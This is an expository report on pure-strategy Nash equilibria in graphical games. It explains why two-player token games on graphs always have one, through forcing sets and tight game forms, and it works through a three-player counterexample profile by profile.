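# When graphical games have no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium

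## Graphs, strategies and equilibrium

Game theory studies situations in which several players each choose a plan of action and each player's result depends on everyone's plans. A graphical game is described partly by a graph, which is a set of points with lines or arrows joining some of them. In one family of these games, the players move a token along arrows from point to point, either forever or until it reaches a point with no arrows leading out. Chess belongs to this family if each arrangement of the pieces, together with whose turn it is, counts as a point and each legal move counts as an arrow.

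A player's strategy is a complete plan for the game, and it is pure if it involves no randomness. A profile consists of one strategy for each player. It is a Nash equilibrium if no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, describe an equilibrium as a situation in which each player is satisfied with their choice after the fact. They note that people often use it to predict how a game will come out, which is possible only if an equilibrium exists. Some finite games on graphs have no pure equilibrium, so whatever pure strategies the players adopt, at least one of them would do better to switch. For games with a token, whether this can happen depends on the number of players. Two-player games always have a pure equilibrium, provided that all endless plays count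 as the same result, but games with three or more players may have none.

### Two meanings of "graphical game"

Two unrelated families of games are called graphical games. The older use comes from Alan Washburn's *Deterministic graphical games* (1990), first issued as a technical report in May 1986, according to Washburn's publication list at the Naval Postgraduate School. In Washburn's games, two players with directly opposed interests move a token along the arrows of a finite graph, each seeing the other's moves. The token can go round in circles, so play may never end. Washburn wrote that the natural way to deal with endless play is "to simply permit it" (quoted in Gurvich's *Backward induction in presence of cycles*, 2017). Later authors kept the graph and the token but allowed any number of players with any preferences.

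The other use began with *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (Kearns, Littman and Singh, 2001), which gives a compact way to write down games with many players. Each point of the graph is a player. Everyone acts once, at the same time, and a player's payoff depends only on that player's own action and the actions of the neighbours in the graph. One of the paper's examples is a salesperson competing with colleagues in adjoining regions. In a game of thirty players with two actions each, a full payoff table for a single player has 2^30 entries, more than a billion. If that player has three neighbours, a table of sixteen entries is enough.

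Andersson, Hansen and colleagues point out in a footnote to *Deterministic Graphical Games Revisited* that the two ideas are unrelated, but both are still called graphical games. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* (2026) uses the name in the second sense, with arrows instead of lines. An arrow from one player to another means that the first player's payoff depends on what the second one does. This report uses "deterministic graphical game" for the kind with a token and "network game" for the kind with neighbours. Two sections are only about network games, "Networks of players: when a pure equilibrium is missing" and "How often a pure equilibrium is missing and how hard it is to tell". The remaining sections are mainly about deterministic graphical games.

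### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is the smallest game without a pure equilibrium. Two players each lay down a coin at the same time. Player 1 wins if the faces match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Each cell in the table lists player 1's payoff first and player 2's second.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

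Suppose both players plan to show heads. Player 2 loses, and would win by switching to tails. Player 1 would then switch to tails, player 2 would switch back to heads, and player 1 would do the same, which returns them to where they began. These four profitable changes pass through all four strategy profiles, so none of the profiles is an equilibrium. Every smaller game has a pure-strategy equilibrium, because if one of two players has only a single strategy, the other picks the best reply to it and neither has a reason to change.

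*Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the general concept of equilibrium. Nash's theorem states that every game with finitely many players and finitely many pure strategies has an equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, which are lotteries over their pure ones. In the equilibrium of matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability. The section "What randomising restores and what it does not" discusses the theorem's conditions, which matter a good deal when play can go on for ever.

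Matching pennies is already a network game, with two points and a line between them, so network games can lack a pure equilibrium. The interesting questions are which networks lack one and how often. A pure equilibrium is harder to rule out in games with a token, because the players take turns and can see what has happened. Apt and Simon show the difference by having the two players in matching pennies lay down their coins one after the other. Player 1 still has two strategies, but player 2 now has four, since a plan must specify a reply to heads and a reply to tails. The plan "always show the opposite face" wins for player 2 whatever player 1 does. It forms a pure equilibrium with either choice by player 1, and there are no others. The simultaneous game was unstable because each player had to choose without seeing the other's coin, so a game with full information can lack a pure equilibrium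 only for some other reason.

### The game with a token

Boros, Gurvich and Makino (2025), in *On Nash Equilibria in Play-Once and Terminal Deterministic Graphical Games*, set out the general model. A deterministic graphical game consists of

- a finite directed graph, whose points are the positions and whose arrows are the moves;
- a division of the positions, which gives each position with at least one outgoing arrow to exactly one player and leaves over the terminals, the positions with no outgoing arrow, where play ends;
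- a starting position that is not a terminal;
- for each player, a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst.

The outcomes are the terminals and the cyclic outcome *c*, which stands for play that never ends (Boros, Gurvich and Makino write it as ∞). The games have no chance moves and no hidden information. Washburn's original games are the special case in which two players rank the outcomes in opposite orders and endless play counts as a draw.

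A strategy in this model selects one outgoing arrow at every position the player controls. The choice depends only on the position, not on the route the token took to get there. Such strategies are called stationary. A player with three positions and two arrows at each therefore has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 strategies. Once every player has chosen a strategy, the course of play is fixed, because the token starts at the starting position and follows the selected arrow from each position that is not a terminal. There are only finitely many positions, so the token either reaches a terminal or returns to a position it has already visited. If it returns, it leaves by the same arrow as before and repeats the same circuit for ever. Boros, Gurvich and colleagues (2016), in *A three-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria*, call the resulting shape a lasso, meaning a possibly empty path followed by a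 loop.

Chess shows why the model has to allow play to return to an earlier position. It has only finitely many positions, so a long enough game must repeat one. This is hard to see in a tree diagram, where each repetition has its own branch. In the lecture notes *Games on Graphs*, Etessami removes the artificial stopping rules and considers "unbounded chess", in which a game that goes on for ever counts as a draw.

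Each profile *s* now has a definite outcome, *g*(*s*), and a table can list them all. The profile is a pure equilibrium if no player can reach an outcome they rank above *g*(*s*) by changing only their own strategy. A player who controls several positions may change several arrows at once, which gives them more ways to improve on *g*(*s*) than changing one move at a time would.

### Backward induction, and where it stalls

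If the graph has no cycles, a simple procedure always produces a pure equilibrium. Gurvich (2017), in *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies*, credits the procedure to David Gale and Harold Kuhn. Apt and Simon's *Well-Founded Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (2021) instead traces its apparent first use in game theory to a proof that in any finite chess-like game, either one side can force a win or both can secure a draw.

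In an example adapted from Gurvich, three housemates have to decide who cleans the kitchen. Player 1 can accept the job, which ends the game, or pass it to player 2. Player 2 can accept it or pass it to player 3. Player 3 can accept or refuse, and if player 3 refuses, the kitchen stays dirty. Each player would most like someone else to clean, but would rather clean than leave the kitchen dirty.

Backward induction starts at a position from which every arrow leads to a terminal, here player 3's. Player 3 prefers cleaning to a dirty kitchen, so the procedure selects "accept" and then treats the position as if it were the terminal "player 3 cleans". Every arrow from player 2's position now leads to a terminal too. Player 2 would rather let player 3 clean, and so passes. Player 1 passes for the same reason, and player 3 cleans.

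On a finite graph without cycles the procedure never gets stuck, because the last position before the terminal on a longest path can lead only to terminals. To see why the result is an equilibrium, suppose one player, Ann, departs from the selected arrows while everyone else follows them. At Ann's positions the selected arrow already leads to the best settled outcome available to her, so no other arrow leads to a better one. At the other players' positions the token follows the selected arrow as before. Working back from the terminals one position at a time shows that Ann cannot do better from any position than the outcome the procedure recorded there. The argument holds for any number of players and from every position, including those that play would never reach. A profile that is an equilibrium from every position is called a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and Apt and Simon prove that on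 a finite tree backward induction yields exactly these equilibria when it is run with every possible way of resolving ties.

There can be more ordinary equilibria. The kitchen game has two others, one in which only player 1 accepts and one in which only player 2 does. Both depend on player 3 planning to refuse the job, a plan player 3 would regret if the job ever reached player 3.

If we remove the option of refusing and let player 3 pass the job back to player 1, the three positions form a ring. If nobody accepts, the job circulates for ever and the kitchen stays dirty. The procedure no longer works, because no position is followed only by terminals and so there is nowhere to begin. Player 3's best move depends on player 1's, which depends on player 2's, which depends on player 3's.

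Backward induction can be repaired by cutting off each play when the token returns to an earlier position and writing *c* at the cut, but the result depends on where the token started. The cuts turn the graph into a finite tree, and they are justified because, with stationary strategies, a return does mean endless play. If player 1 moves first, player 3 is the last to move before the return and accepts. If player 2 moves first, player 1 is last and accepts, and player 3, foreseeing this, passes. The procedure therefore selects two different arrows at player 3's position, whereas a stationary strategy must commit to one. This does no harm if the starting position on the ring is fixed, but if an earlier position lets a player decide where the token enters the ring, both selections belong to the same game and conflict.

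The ring still has three pure equilibria, the profiles in which exactly one housemate accepts. (When player 1 accepts, player 3's plan to pass is no longer an empty threat, because passing brings the job to someone who will do it.) So when the procedure stalls, an equilibrium may still exist, but this has to be shown another way.

Andersson and colleagues give two small examples of how games with cycles differ from games on trees. In both, a token moves between two positions, one belonging to Max, who collects a payment at the end, and the other to Min, who makes it. In the first example, Min can stop the game by paying 1, and Max can stop it by accepting −1, that is, by paying Min 1. Endless play pays 0, which is better for each player than stopping, so in equilibrium the game never ends. In the second example, only Max can stop, and collects 1 by doing so. Both positions are worth 1, because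 Min can only move the token back to Max. On a tree, knowing the value of every position is enough to play well, but it is not enough here, because a Max who follows the rule "move to a position worth at least as much as this one" may hand the token back every time and never collect.

Gurvich modifies backward induction to handle cycles, but the modified version works only for two players, and the equilibrium it finds need not be subgame-perfect.

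### Why ties can be left out

The model lets players rank outcomes, and real preferences often include ties. For example, a housemate may not care which of the other two does the cleaning. Ties make no difference to the question of existence because, as Boros, Gurvich and Makino put it, breaking ties may destroy an equilibrium but cannot create one. Suppose we break every tie in a game, in any way, and leave the other comparisons alone. Any switch that was an improvement for a player in the old ranking is still an improvement in the new one. So if a profile is an equilibrium of the new game, meaning that no player has an improving switch, it was also an equilibrium of the old game.

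Matching pennies shows how a small change in payoffs can eliminate pure-strategy equilibria. If player 2 wants the coins to differ and player 1 does not care, both profiles with different faces are equilibria, because neither player gains by switching. If player 1 even slightly prefers a match, neither profile is still an equilibrium.

It follows that if a game with ties has no pure equilibrium, breaking the ties in any way produces a game with strict rankings that has no pure equilibrium either. A proof that a graph has a pure equilibrium for all strict rankings therefore also covers rankings with ties. The number of strict rankings is also finite, so the question can be settled by a finite check for any given graph with its positions assigned to players and a start fixed. With three terminals and the cyclic outcome, each player can rank the four outcomes in 24 ways, which gives 24³ = 13,824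 combinations for three players.

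## Why two players always have a pure equilibrium

Backward induction can get stuck in a game with cycles, but for two players another method always finds a pure equilibrium. It first solves the easier problem of finding which outcomes each player can force, then uses the answers to build an equilibrium for any preferences the players have.

A small game will serve as the example. It has two positions, *w* and *z*, and two terminals, *a2* and *a3*. Player 2 controls *w* and can either end the game at *a2* or move the token to *z*. Player 3 controls *z* and can either end the game at *a3* or move the token to *w*. If both keep moving, play never ends and the outcome is *c*. Player 2 ranks the outcomes *a3* > *a2* > *c*, and player 3 ranks them *c* > *a3* > *a2*. (The players are numbered 2 and 3 because this cycle is part of a three-player game in the next section.)

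### Which results a player can force

A player can force a set of outcomes from a position if some strategy of that player leads from there to an outcome in the set, whatever the other player does. When the set contains only terminals, we can find all such positions by working backwards:

1. Put the terminals of the set into a collection *X*.
2. If the forcing player controls a position outside *X* that has an arrow into *X*, add the position and record the arrow.
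3. If the opponent controls a position outside *X* and all of its arrows lead into *X*, add the position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no position qualifies.

Suppose player 2 wants the game to end and does not mind where. *X* starts with *a2* and *a3*. Position *w* joins by step 2, because player 2 can move from there to *a2*. Both arrows from *z* now lead into *X*, so *z* joins by step 3. Player 2 can therefore make the game end from either position by planning to choose *a2* at *w*. If player 2 wants the game to end at *a3*, *X* starts with *a3* alone and nothing joins it, because *w* has no arrow to *a3* and player 3 can avoid *a3* by moving from *z* to *w*.

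The procedure is correct because every recorded arrow, and every arrow from an opponent's position in *X*, leads to a member of *X* that joined earlier. The token therefore cannot go round in a circle and must reach one of the chosen terminals.

At any position outside *X* where the forcing player moves, no arrow leads into *X*, or step 2 would have added the position. Where the opponent moves, at least one arrow stays outside *X*, or step 3 would have added the position. By always choosing such an arrow, the opponent keeps the token out of *X*. Play then either goes on forever or ends at a terminal that the forcing player did not want.

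Gurvich notes that Ken Thompson published the same method in 1986, under the name "retrograde analysis", for solving chess endgames. The method's running time grows in proportion to the number of positions and arrows.

### Games with only wins and losses

Suppose every outcome is a win for one player and a loss for the other. Let Alice be the player who wins if play never ends, let Bob be the other player, and build *X* for the terminals at which Bob wins.

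From any position in *X*, Bob wins by following the recorded arrows. From any other position, Alice wins by keeping the token outside *X*, since play then ends at one of her own terminals or never ends. So exactly one player has a winning strategy from each position. These two strategies form an equilibrium because the winner cannot do better and the loser cannot win by changing strategy. *X* does not depend on the starting position, so the same pair is an equilibrium from every start.

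Bob has to bring the game to an end, while Alice only has to stay out of *X*. Staying out of *X* is enough for her only because all endless plays count as one outcome. If she won on some cycles and lost on others, it would not be enough, and even two players may then have no pure equilibrium, as shown in the section "How endless play is scored, and the counterexamples this allows".

Two runs of the procedure are enough to solve chess, which has three possible results if endless play counts as a draw. One run finds the positions from which White can force a win, and the other finds those from which Black can. From any remaining position, each player can keep the token out of the other's winning region and so secure at least a draw. Boros and colleagues trace this line of work to a talk by Zermelo in 1912. König and Kalmár later showed that in every chess-like game between two players with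 opposed interests, both players have stationary strategies that are optimal from every position.

### From wins and losses to any preferences

Most pairs of players are not complete opponents. In the example, both players prefer *a3* to *a2*. The win-or-lose result still applies if we take any set of outcomes and count those in the set as wins for Alice and all the others as wins for Bob. One of them can then force a win, so either Alice can force the outcome into the set or Bob can keep it out.

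This fact is all we need to construct an equilibrium. The proof below follows Gurvich, with piles of outcomes in place of his notation. At the start, all outcomes are in a common pool. Alice's pile may take outcomes from the pool as long as she likes them no better than anything that stays behind, and Bob's pile works in the same way with his preferences. There are two further rules:

- Bob must not be able to force the result into Alice's pile.
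- Alice must not be able to force the result into Bob's pile.

The pool can never be emptied into the two piles. If it were empty, every outcome outside Alice's pile would be in Bob's. Bob cannot force the result into Alice's pile, so Alice would be able to force it into Bob's, which the second rule forbids. So at some point no more outcomes can be moved to either pile, and some remain in the pool.

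Let *a* be the outcome that Alice likes least among those still in the pool. The only reason it cannot be added to her pile is that Bob could then force the result into that pile. So Bob has a strategy *y* that limits the result to *a* and the outcomes already in Alice's pile.

We can add *a* to Bob's pile only together with every outcome in the pool that he likes no better than *a*. We cannot add this group either, so Alice has a strategy *x* that limits the result to the group and the outcomes already in Bob's pile.

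If Alice plays *x* and Bob plays *y*, the outcome is *a*, because only *a* satisfies both limits. If Alice switches while Bob keeps to *y*, she can get only *a* or something from her own pile, and she likes nothing in that pile better than *a*. If Bob switches while Alice keeps to *x*, he can get only outcomes that he likes no better than *a*. So *x* and *y* form a pure equilibrium.

The proof is also a practical method, since each attempt to move outcomes to a pile requires solving one win-or-lose game, and there are at most twice as many of these games as outcomes. Checking every profile would take far longer on a large graph.

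### An equilibrium for each start, but not for both

The starting position matters in this proof because what a player can force depends on where the token is, as the example shows.

Suppose the game starts at *w*. Player 2 likes *c* least, and player 3 cannot force it, because player 2 can end the game at *a2*. So *c* goes in player 2's pile. Player 2's next-worst outcome is *a2*. It cannot go in player 2's pile, because player 3 can limit the result to *c* and *a2* by planning to move from *z* to *w*. It cannot go in player 3's pile either, because player 2 can force it at once. The procedure stops here. In the equilibrium, player 2 ends the game at *a2* and player 3 moves from *z* to *w*.

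If the game starts at *z*, *c* again goes to player 2's pile, and *a2* again cannot join it. But player 2 can no longer force *a2*, because player 3 can end the game at *a3* first. So *a2* goes to player 3's pile, leaving only *a3* in the pool. Player 3 can force *a3* by choosing it, and player 2 can limit the result to *a2* or *a3* by choosing *a2* at *w*. These two choices form an equilibrium in which the game ends at *a3* without reaching *w*.

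With two strategies each, the players have only four profiles, and the table below checks them all from both starts.

| Player 2 at *w* | Player 3 at *z* | Starting at *w* | Starting at *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ends at *a2* | ends at *a3* | *a2*; player 2 gains by moving to *z* | *a3*; **equilibrium** |
| ends at *a2* | moves to *w* | *a2*; **equilibrium** | *a2*; player 3 gains by ending at *a3* |
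| moves to *z* | ends at *a3* | *a3*; player 3 gains by moving to *w* | *a3*; player 3 gains by moving to *w* |
| moves to *z* | moves to *w* | *c*; player 2 gains by ending at *a2* | *c*; player 2 gains by ending at *a2* |

The game has exactly one equilibrium from each starting position. The two equilibria differ only in player 3's move at *z*, so no profile is an equilibrium from both. If the game starts at *z*, moving to *w* lets player 2 end the game at *a2*, which player 3 likes least. If the game starts at *w*, it reaches *z* only when player 2's strategy is not to end at *a2*. Moving back to *w* then produces endless play, which player 3 likes best. A stationary strategy must prescribe the same move at *z* in both situations.

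The game therefore has no subgame-perfect equilibrium in stationary strategies. The section "What memory of past moves restores" discusses this. König and Kalmár's result implies that such an equilibrium would exist if the players had opposed preferences.

### Playing safe

*Computing lexicographically safe Nash equilibria in finite two-person games* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2021) gives another proof of the two-player result. In this proof, one player, Alice, can choose her strategy without knowing the preferences of the other, Bob. To compare two strategies, she lists the outcomes each could lead to, crosses out those on both lists, and finds the worst remaining outcome for her. The strategy that cannot lead to that outcome is safer. If Alice plays her safest strategy, Bob has a best reply that makes the pair an equilibrium. The same is true with the roles reversed.

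This also shows why player 3's plan in the example depends on the start. If play starts at *z*, ending at *a3* can lead only to *a3*, while moving to *w* can lead to *a2* or *c*. The worst of these for player 3 is *a2*, so ending at *a3* is safer. If play starts at *w*, ending at *a3* can lead to *a2* or *a3*, and moving to *w* can lead to *a2* or *c*. Player 3 crosses out *a2*, which appears in both, then compares *a3* with *c* and finds that moving to *w* is safer.

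Safe play can leave both players worse off. Suppose Alice can end a game at a bad terminal or pass the token to Bob, who can end it at the same bad terminal or at a good one, and both prefer the good one. Ending the game can lead Alice only to the bad terminal, while passing can lead to either. After she crosses out the bad terminal, only the good one remains, and under the rule it counts against passing. Bob also chooses the bad terminal under the rule. Their two safest strategies form an equilibrium, since neither player can reach the good terminal alone, but both would be better off in the game's other equilibrium. Two safest strategies can also fail to form an equilibrium, because each player's safe strategy needs a suitable reply, which may differ from the other's safe strategy.

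### Tight game forms

The argument with the piles used only one fact about the game: for any set of outcomes, one player can force the result into the set or the other can force it out. Whether this holds depends only on the game form, which is the table that lists the outcome of every profile without the players' preferences. A game form with this property is tight. For two-player game forms, the following four properties are equivalent:

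- **Nash-solvability:** there is a pure equilibrium for all preferences of the two players.
- **Zero-sum solvability:** there is a pure equilibrium whenever the players' preferences are exactly opposed.
- **Win-or-lose solvability:** there is a pure equilibrium whenever every outcome is a win for one player and a loss for the other.
- **Tightness.**

Nash-solvability implies zero-sum solvability, which implies win-or-lose solvability, because each condition covers fewer kinds of preferences than the one before. Win-or-lose solvability in turn implies tightness. To see why, suppose a game form is not tight. Then there is a set of outcomes that Alice cannot force the result into and Bob cannot force it out of. Suppose Alice wins on this set and Bob wins on the rest. Each player has a winning reply to every strategy of the other, so the loser in any profile can switch and win, and the game has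 no pure equilibrium. This happens in matching pennies, where neither player can force the coins to match or to differ. The argument with the piles shows that tightness implies Nash-solvability, so all four properties are equivalent.

*On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2022) reports that Edmonds and Fulkerson proved the last three properties equivalent in 1970, and that Gurvich added Nash-solvability to the equivalence in 1975. Gurvich repeated the proof in a more focused paper in 1989. The proof's algorithm took time exponential in the number of outcomes, and the faster method with the piles came later.

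A game form can be tight even if the players choose at the same time. In one voting scheme that Gurvich and Naumova describe, Alice and Bob each veto one of three candidates without seeing the other's veto. If they veto the same one, a fixed rule picks a winner from the other two. No matter how we divide the three candidates into two groups, one group has at most one member, and the player who wants to keep the winner out of that group can do so with a single veto. The form is therefore tight, so the vote has a pure equilibrium for all preferences.

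Boros, Čepek and Gurvich (*Separable discrete functions*, 2017) report that there is no known polynomial-time test for whether any given table is tight, although Fredman and Khachiyan found a test that is only slightly slower than polynomial. Two-player games with a token don't need a test, because the forcing construction proves that their game forms are tight.

### What fails with a third player

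With three or more players, a game form is tight if, for every coalition and every set of outcomes, either the coalition can force the outcome into the set or the remaining players, acting together, can keep it out. The forcing construction still works if we treat each side as a single player, so deterministic graphical games have tight game forms for any number of players. Butyrin, Gurvich and colleagues (2024) also point this out in *A Counterexample to Conjecture "Catch 22"*.

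Other games can stop being tight when a third player joins. *Monotone bargaining is Nash-solvable* (Gurvich and Koshevoy, 2017) studies dealers who exchange objects under a rule about the order of their offers. With two dealers, the game form is always tight, but with three dealers who own two objects each, it is neither tight nor Nash-solvable.

For games with a token, the two-player proof does not extend to three players because tightness no longer guarantees an equilibrium. In the two-player proof, Bob has a strategy that limits what Alice can get, and Alice has one that limits what Bob can get. With a third player, Claire, it may take Bob and Claire together to limit Alice, and Alice and Claire together to limit Bob. These plans may require different strategies from Claire, who also has her own preferences.

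A game form with three players and two strategies each is enough to show the failure. In the table below, player 1 chooses up or down, player 2 left or right, and player 3 front or back. The outcomes are *p*, *q*, *r* and *s*, and the number after each outcome indicates a player who gains by switching.

| | Front, left | Front, right | Back, left | Back, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | *p* (3) | *p* (3) | *s* (1) | *r* (2) |
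| **Down** | *p* (2) | *q* (1) | *q* (3) | *q* (1) |

Player 1 ranks the outcomes *r* > *p* > *q* > *s*, player 2 ranks them *q* > *p* > *s* > *r*, and player 3 ranks them *r* > *s* > *p* > *q*. In each of the eight profiles, at least one player gains by switching, so there is no pure equilibrium.

The form is nevertheless tight. Player 1's strategy "up" can lead to *p*, *r* or *s*, and "down" can lead to *p* or *q*. If player 1 cannot force the result into a given set, each strategy can lead to an outcome outside it, so the outcomes outside the set include *p*, or *q* together with *r* or *s*. In every case, the other two players can keep the result out of the set. They can force *p* by choosing front and left, limit the result to *q* or *r* by choosing back and right, or limit it to *q* or *s* by choosing back and left. The same check works for players 2 and 3.

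Boros and colleagues credit an example of this size, the smallest possible, to Andrew Volgin, who suggested it in 2012 as a high-school student. The earliest example, from Gurvich's 1975 paper, has two strategies for two of the players and four for the third. Another has only three outcomes but six strategies for each player. None of these three forms comes from a game with a token. The one in the table doesn't either, because a player with two strategies has only one real choice to make, and games with one choice per player always have a pure equilibrium (see "Conditions that guarantee a pure equilibrium with three or more players").

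Tightness is not necessary for equilibrium with three players either. Gurvich claimed in 1975 that every Nash-solvable game form is tight, for any number of players, but Vladimir Danilov found a counterexample in 1987, and Gurvich and Koshevoy note that the 1989 paper corrected the mistake. Some game forms with three players and two strategies each have a pure equilibrium for all preferences but are not tight. So for three players, we cannot tell whether a pure equilibrium exists from the fact that every game with a token has a tight game form.

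## A three-player game with no pure equilibrium

Adding a third player can leave a token game without a pure equilibrium, even if the graph has only one short cycle. Boros and colleagues found an example with three terminals, four positions where a player has to choose, and the cyclic outcome *c*.

| Player | Moves | Ranking of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at *s*, where play starts: to *v* or to *z* | *a2* and *c* above *a1*; *a1* above *a3* |
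| 2 | at *v*: to *w* or to *a1*; at *w*: to *z* or to *a2* | *a3* > *a1* > *a2* > *c* |
| 3 | at *z*: to *w* or to *a3* | *a1* and *c* above *a3*; *a3* above *a2* |

The only cycle runs between *w* and *z*. These two positions and their terminals make up the small game from the previous section, and players 2 and 3 rank its outcomes as they did there. This game adds player 1, who moves only once, and an extra position *v* for player 2, where the game can end early at *a1*.

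### All sixteen profiles

Players 1 and 3 have two strategies each and player 2 has four, so there are sixteen profiles. For each profile, the table gives the outcome and a change of strategy that benefits the player who makes it.

| | Player 1 at *s* | Player 2 at *v* | Player 2 at *w* | Player 3 at *z* | Outcome | Profitable change | New outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *v* | *w* | *z* | *w* | *c* | player 2: *a1* at *v* | *a1* |
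| 2 | *v* | *w* | *z* | *a3* | *a3* | player 3: *w* | *c* |
| 3 | *v* | *w* | *a2* | *w* | *a2* | player 2: *a1* at *v* | *a1* |
| 4 | *v* | *w* | *a2* | *a3* | *a2* | player 2: *z* at *w* | *a3* |
| 5 | *v* | *a1* | *z* | *w* | *a1* | player 1: *z* | *c* |
| 6 | *v* | *a1* | *z* | *a3* | *a1* | player 2: *w* at *v* | *a3* |
| 7 | *v* | *a1* | *a2* | *w* | *a1* | player 1: *z* | *a2* |
| 8 | *v* | *a1* | *a2* | *a3* | *a1* | player 2: *w* at *v* and *z* at *w* | *a3* |
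| 9 | *z* | *w* | *z* | *w* | *c* | player 2: *a2* at *w* | *a2* |
| 10 | *z* | *w* | *z* | *a3* | *a3* | player 3: *w* | *c* |
| 11 | *z* | *w* | *a2* | *w* | *a2* | player 3: *a3* | *a3* |
| 12 | *z* | *w* | *a2* | *a3* | *a3* | player 1: *v* | *a2* |
| 13 | *z* | *a1* | *z* | *w* | *c* | player 2: *a2* at *w* | *a2* |
| 14 | *z* | *a1* | *z* | *a3* | *a3* | player 1: *v* | *a1* |
| 15 | *z* | *a1* | *a2* | *w* | *a2* | player 3: *a3* | *a3* |
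| 16 | *z* | *a1* | *a2* | *a3* | *a3* | player 1: *v* | *a1* |

In every row, at least one player can gain by changing strategy alone, so the game has no pure equilibrium. In profile 14, player 3 could also gain, by moving to *w*. In each of the other fifteen profiles, only one player can gain.

Profile 8 is the only one in which the player who gains has to change two arrows at once. If player 2 changes only the arrow at *v*, the token goes to *w* and the game ends at *a2*, which is worse for player 2 than *a1*. If player 2 changes only the arrow at *w*, the outcome stays the same, because the token never reaches *w*. If a fourth player with the same ranking as player 2 controlled *w*, profile 8 would be an equilibrium, because neither of them could reach *a3* alone, though both would prefer it. So the game has no equilibrium only because the same player controls *v* and *w*.

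### An improvement cycle

An improvement cycle is a sequence of profiles that returns to its start, where each profile comes from the one before by one player's profitable change of strategy. It is a cycle of plans, not of moves, and some of its profiles may lead to plays that end quickly. Matching pennies has one with four changes. The three-player game has one with seven, starting from profile 2, in which the token travels from *s* through *v*, *w* and *z* to *a3*:

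1. Player 3 moves from *z* to *w* instead of ending the game. The token now circulates between *w* and *z*, and the outcome is *c*.
2. Player 2, who likes *c* least, ends the game at *v*. The outcome is *a1*.
3. Player 1 prefers *c* to *a1* and moves to *z*, where the token starts circulating again. The outcome is *c*.
4. Player 2 ends the game at *w*. The outcome is *a2*.
5. Player 3, who likes *a2* least, ends the game at *z*. The outcome is *a3*.
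6. Player 1, who likes *a3* least, moves to *v*, where player 2 still plans to stop. The outcome is *a1*.
7. Player 2 can now reach *a3*, because player 3 plans to end the game there. Player 2 changes both arrows, to *w* at *v* and to *z* at *w*. The outcome is *a3*, and the players are back at profile 2.

Each of these changes gives the player who makes it the best outcome available against the others' current strategies. The players could take other routes. For example, player 2 could choose *a2* at *w* as early as the second step, which shortens the cycle to six changes. But every sequence of profitable changes keeps returning to profile 2, whichever profile it starts from.

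Any finite game without a pure equilibrium has an improvement cycle. In every profile, some player can gain by changing strategy, so such changes can continue forever. Since there are finitely many profiles, some profile must eventually repeat. Le Roux and Pauly describe equilibria as the points where such a process stops.

A game with an improvement cycle can still have an equilibrium. One example is the version of matching pennies in which player 2 sees player 1's coin before laying down their own. If player 1 shows heads and player 2 plans to show heads whatever happens, player 2 loses and switches to "always tails". Player 1 then switches to tails, player 2 switches back to "always heads", and player 1 switches back to heads, which completes the cycle. At either of player 2's turns, switching to "always show the opposite face" would have led to an equilibrium. Milchtaich, in *Potentials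 and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, calls a game weakly acyclic if some sequence of profitable changes leads from every profile to an equilibrium. All games with full information on a finite tree have this property, although many of them also have improvement cycles. The three-player game is not weakly acyclic because it has no equilibrium.

### Why the plans conflict

Player 1's choice decides where the token can enter the cycle between *w* and *z*. If player 1 moves to *z*, the token enters there, and if player 1 moves to *v*, it can enter only at *w*. As the previous section showed, players 2 and 3 have exactly one stable pair of plans for each entry point. In both pairs, player 2 plans to choose *a2* at *w*. At *z*, player 3 plans to end the game at *a3* if the entry point is *z*, and to move to *w* if the entry point is *w*.

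We can use this to prove, without going through the table, that there is no equilibrium. Suppose there is one in which player 1 moves to *z*. The token never visits *v*, so the plans at *w* and *z* must be the stable pair for entry at *z*, and the game ends at *a3*. Player 1 likes this outcome least, so they would do better by moving to *v*, which leads to *a1* or *a2* depending on player 2's plan there.

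Suppose instead that player 1 moves to *v* and player 2 goes on to *w*. The plans at *w* and *z* must be the stable pair for entry at *w*, so the game ends at *a2*. But player 2 could have ended the game at *a1* by stopping at *v*.

That leaves the profiles in which player 1 moves to *v* and player 2 stops at *a1*. The token never reaches *z*, but player 3's plan there still affects what the others would get by switching. If player 3 plans to end the game at *a3*, player 2 gains by going on through *w* and *z* to *a3*. If player 3 plans to move to *w*, player 2 has no reason to go on, but player 1 gains by moving to *z*. The token then goes from *z* to *w*, and the outcome is *a2* or *c*, both of which player 1 prefers to *a1*.

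So neither of player 3's plans keeps both other players where they are. Ending at *a3* keeps player 1 away from *z* but attracts player 2, and moving to *w* has the opposite effect. Player 3 may even like *a1* best and want to preserve it. A plan to end the game if the token comes from *s* and send it back if it comes from *w* would do so, but a stationary strategy cannot make that distinction (see "What memory of past moves restores"). Even if the players randomise separately at each position, the game still has no equilibrium for some numerical payoffs (see "What randomising restores and what it does not").

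This conflict depends on every part of the game. If player 2 or player 3 controlled *s*, only two players would have a choice, and two-player games always have a pure equilibrium. If we removed *v* and let player 1 move straight to *w* or *z*, each player would control one position, and such games always have a pure equilibrium too.

### How the question arose

The question arose from *On Nash-solvability in pure stationary strategies of finite games with perfect information* (Boros and Gurvich, 2002; journal version 2003), which gave every move a cost for every player and treated endless play as infinitely costly. Boros and Gurvich asked whether a pure equilibrium always exists when no cost is negative. Every such game they analysed had one, but they could prove existence only in special cases, such as when each player controls one position.

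If only the last move of a play has a cost, each player in effect ranks the terminals and puts endless play last. Deterministic graphical games are more general in one respect, because each player may rank endless play anywhere. *Possible Generalizations of Zermelo-Kuhn-Gale Theorem*, an undated notice for a talk by Boros and Gurvich, calls the existence of a pure equilibrium in these games a conjecture and "perhaps, the most challenging in the whole positional game theory".

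The question also appears in Gurvich's list of problems in *Nash Equilibria*, where he rated the difficulty of each one in points. He gave this one 400 points and two broader conjectures 500 each, the only higher ratings. He reported that computers had verified those two conjectures on fairly large examples. He hoped both were true but said a counterexample would not surprise him much.

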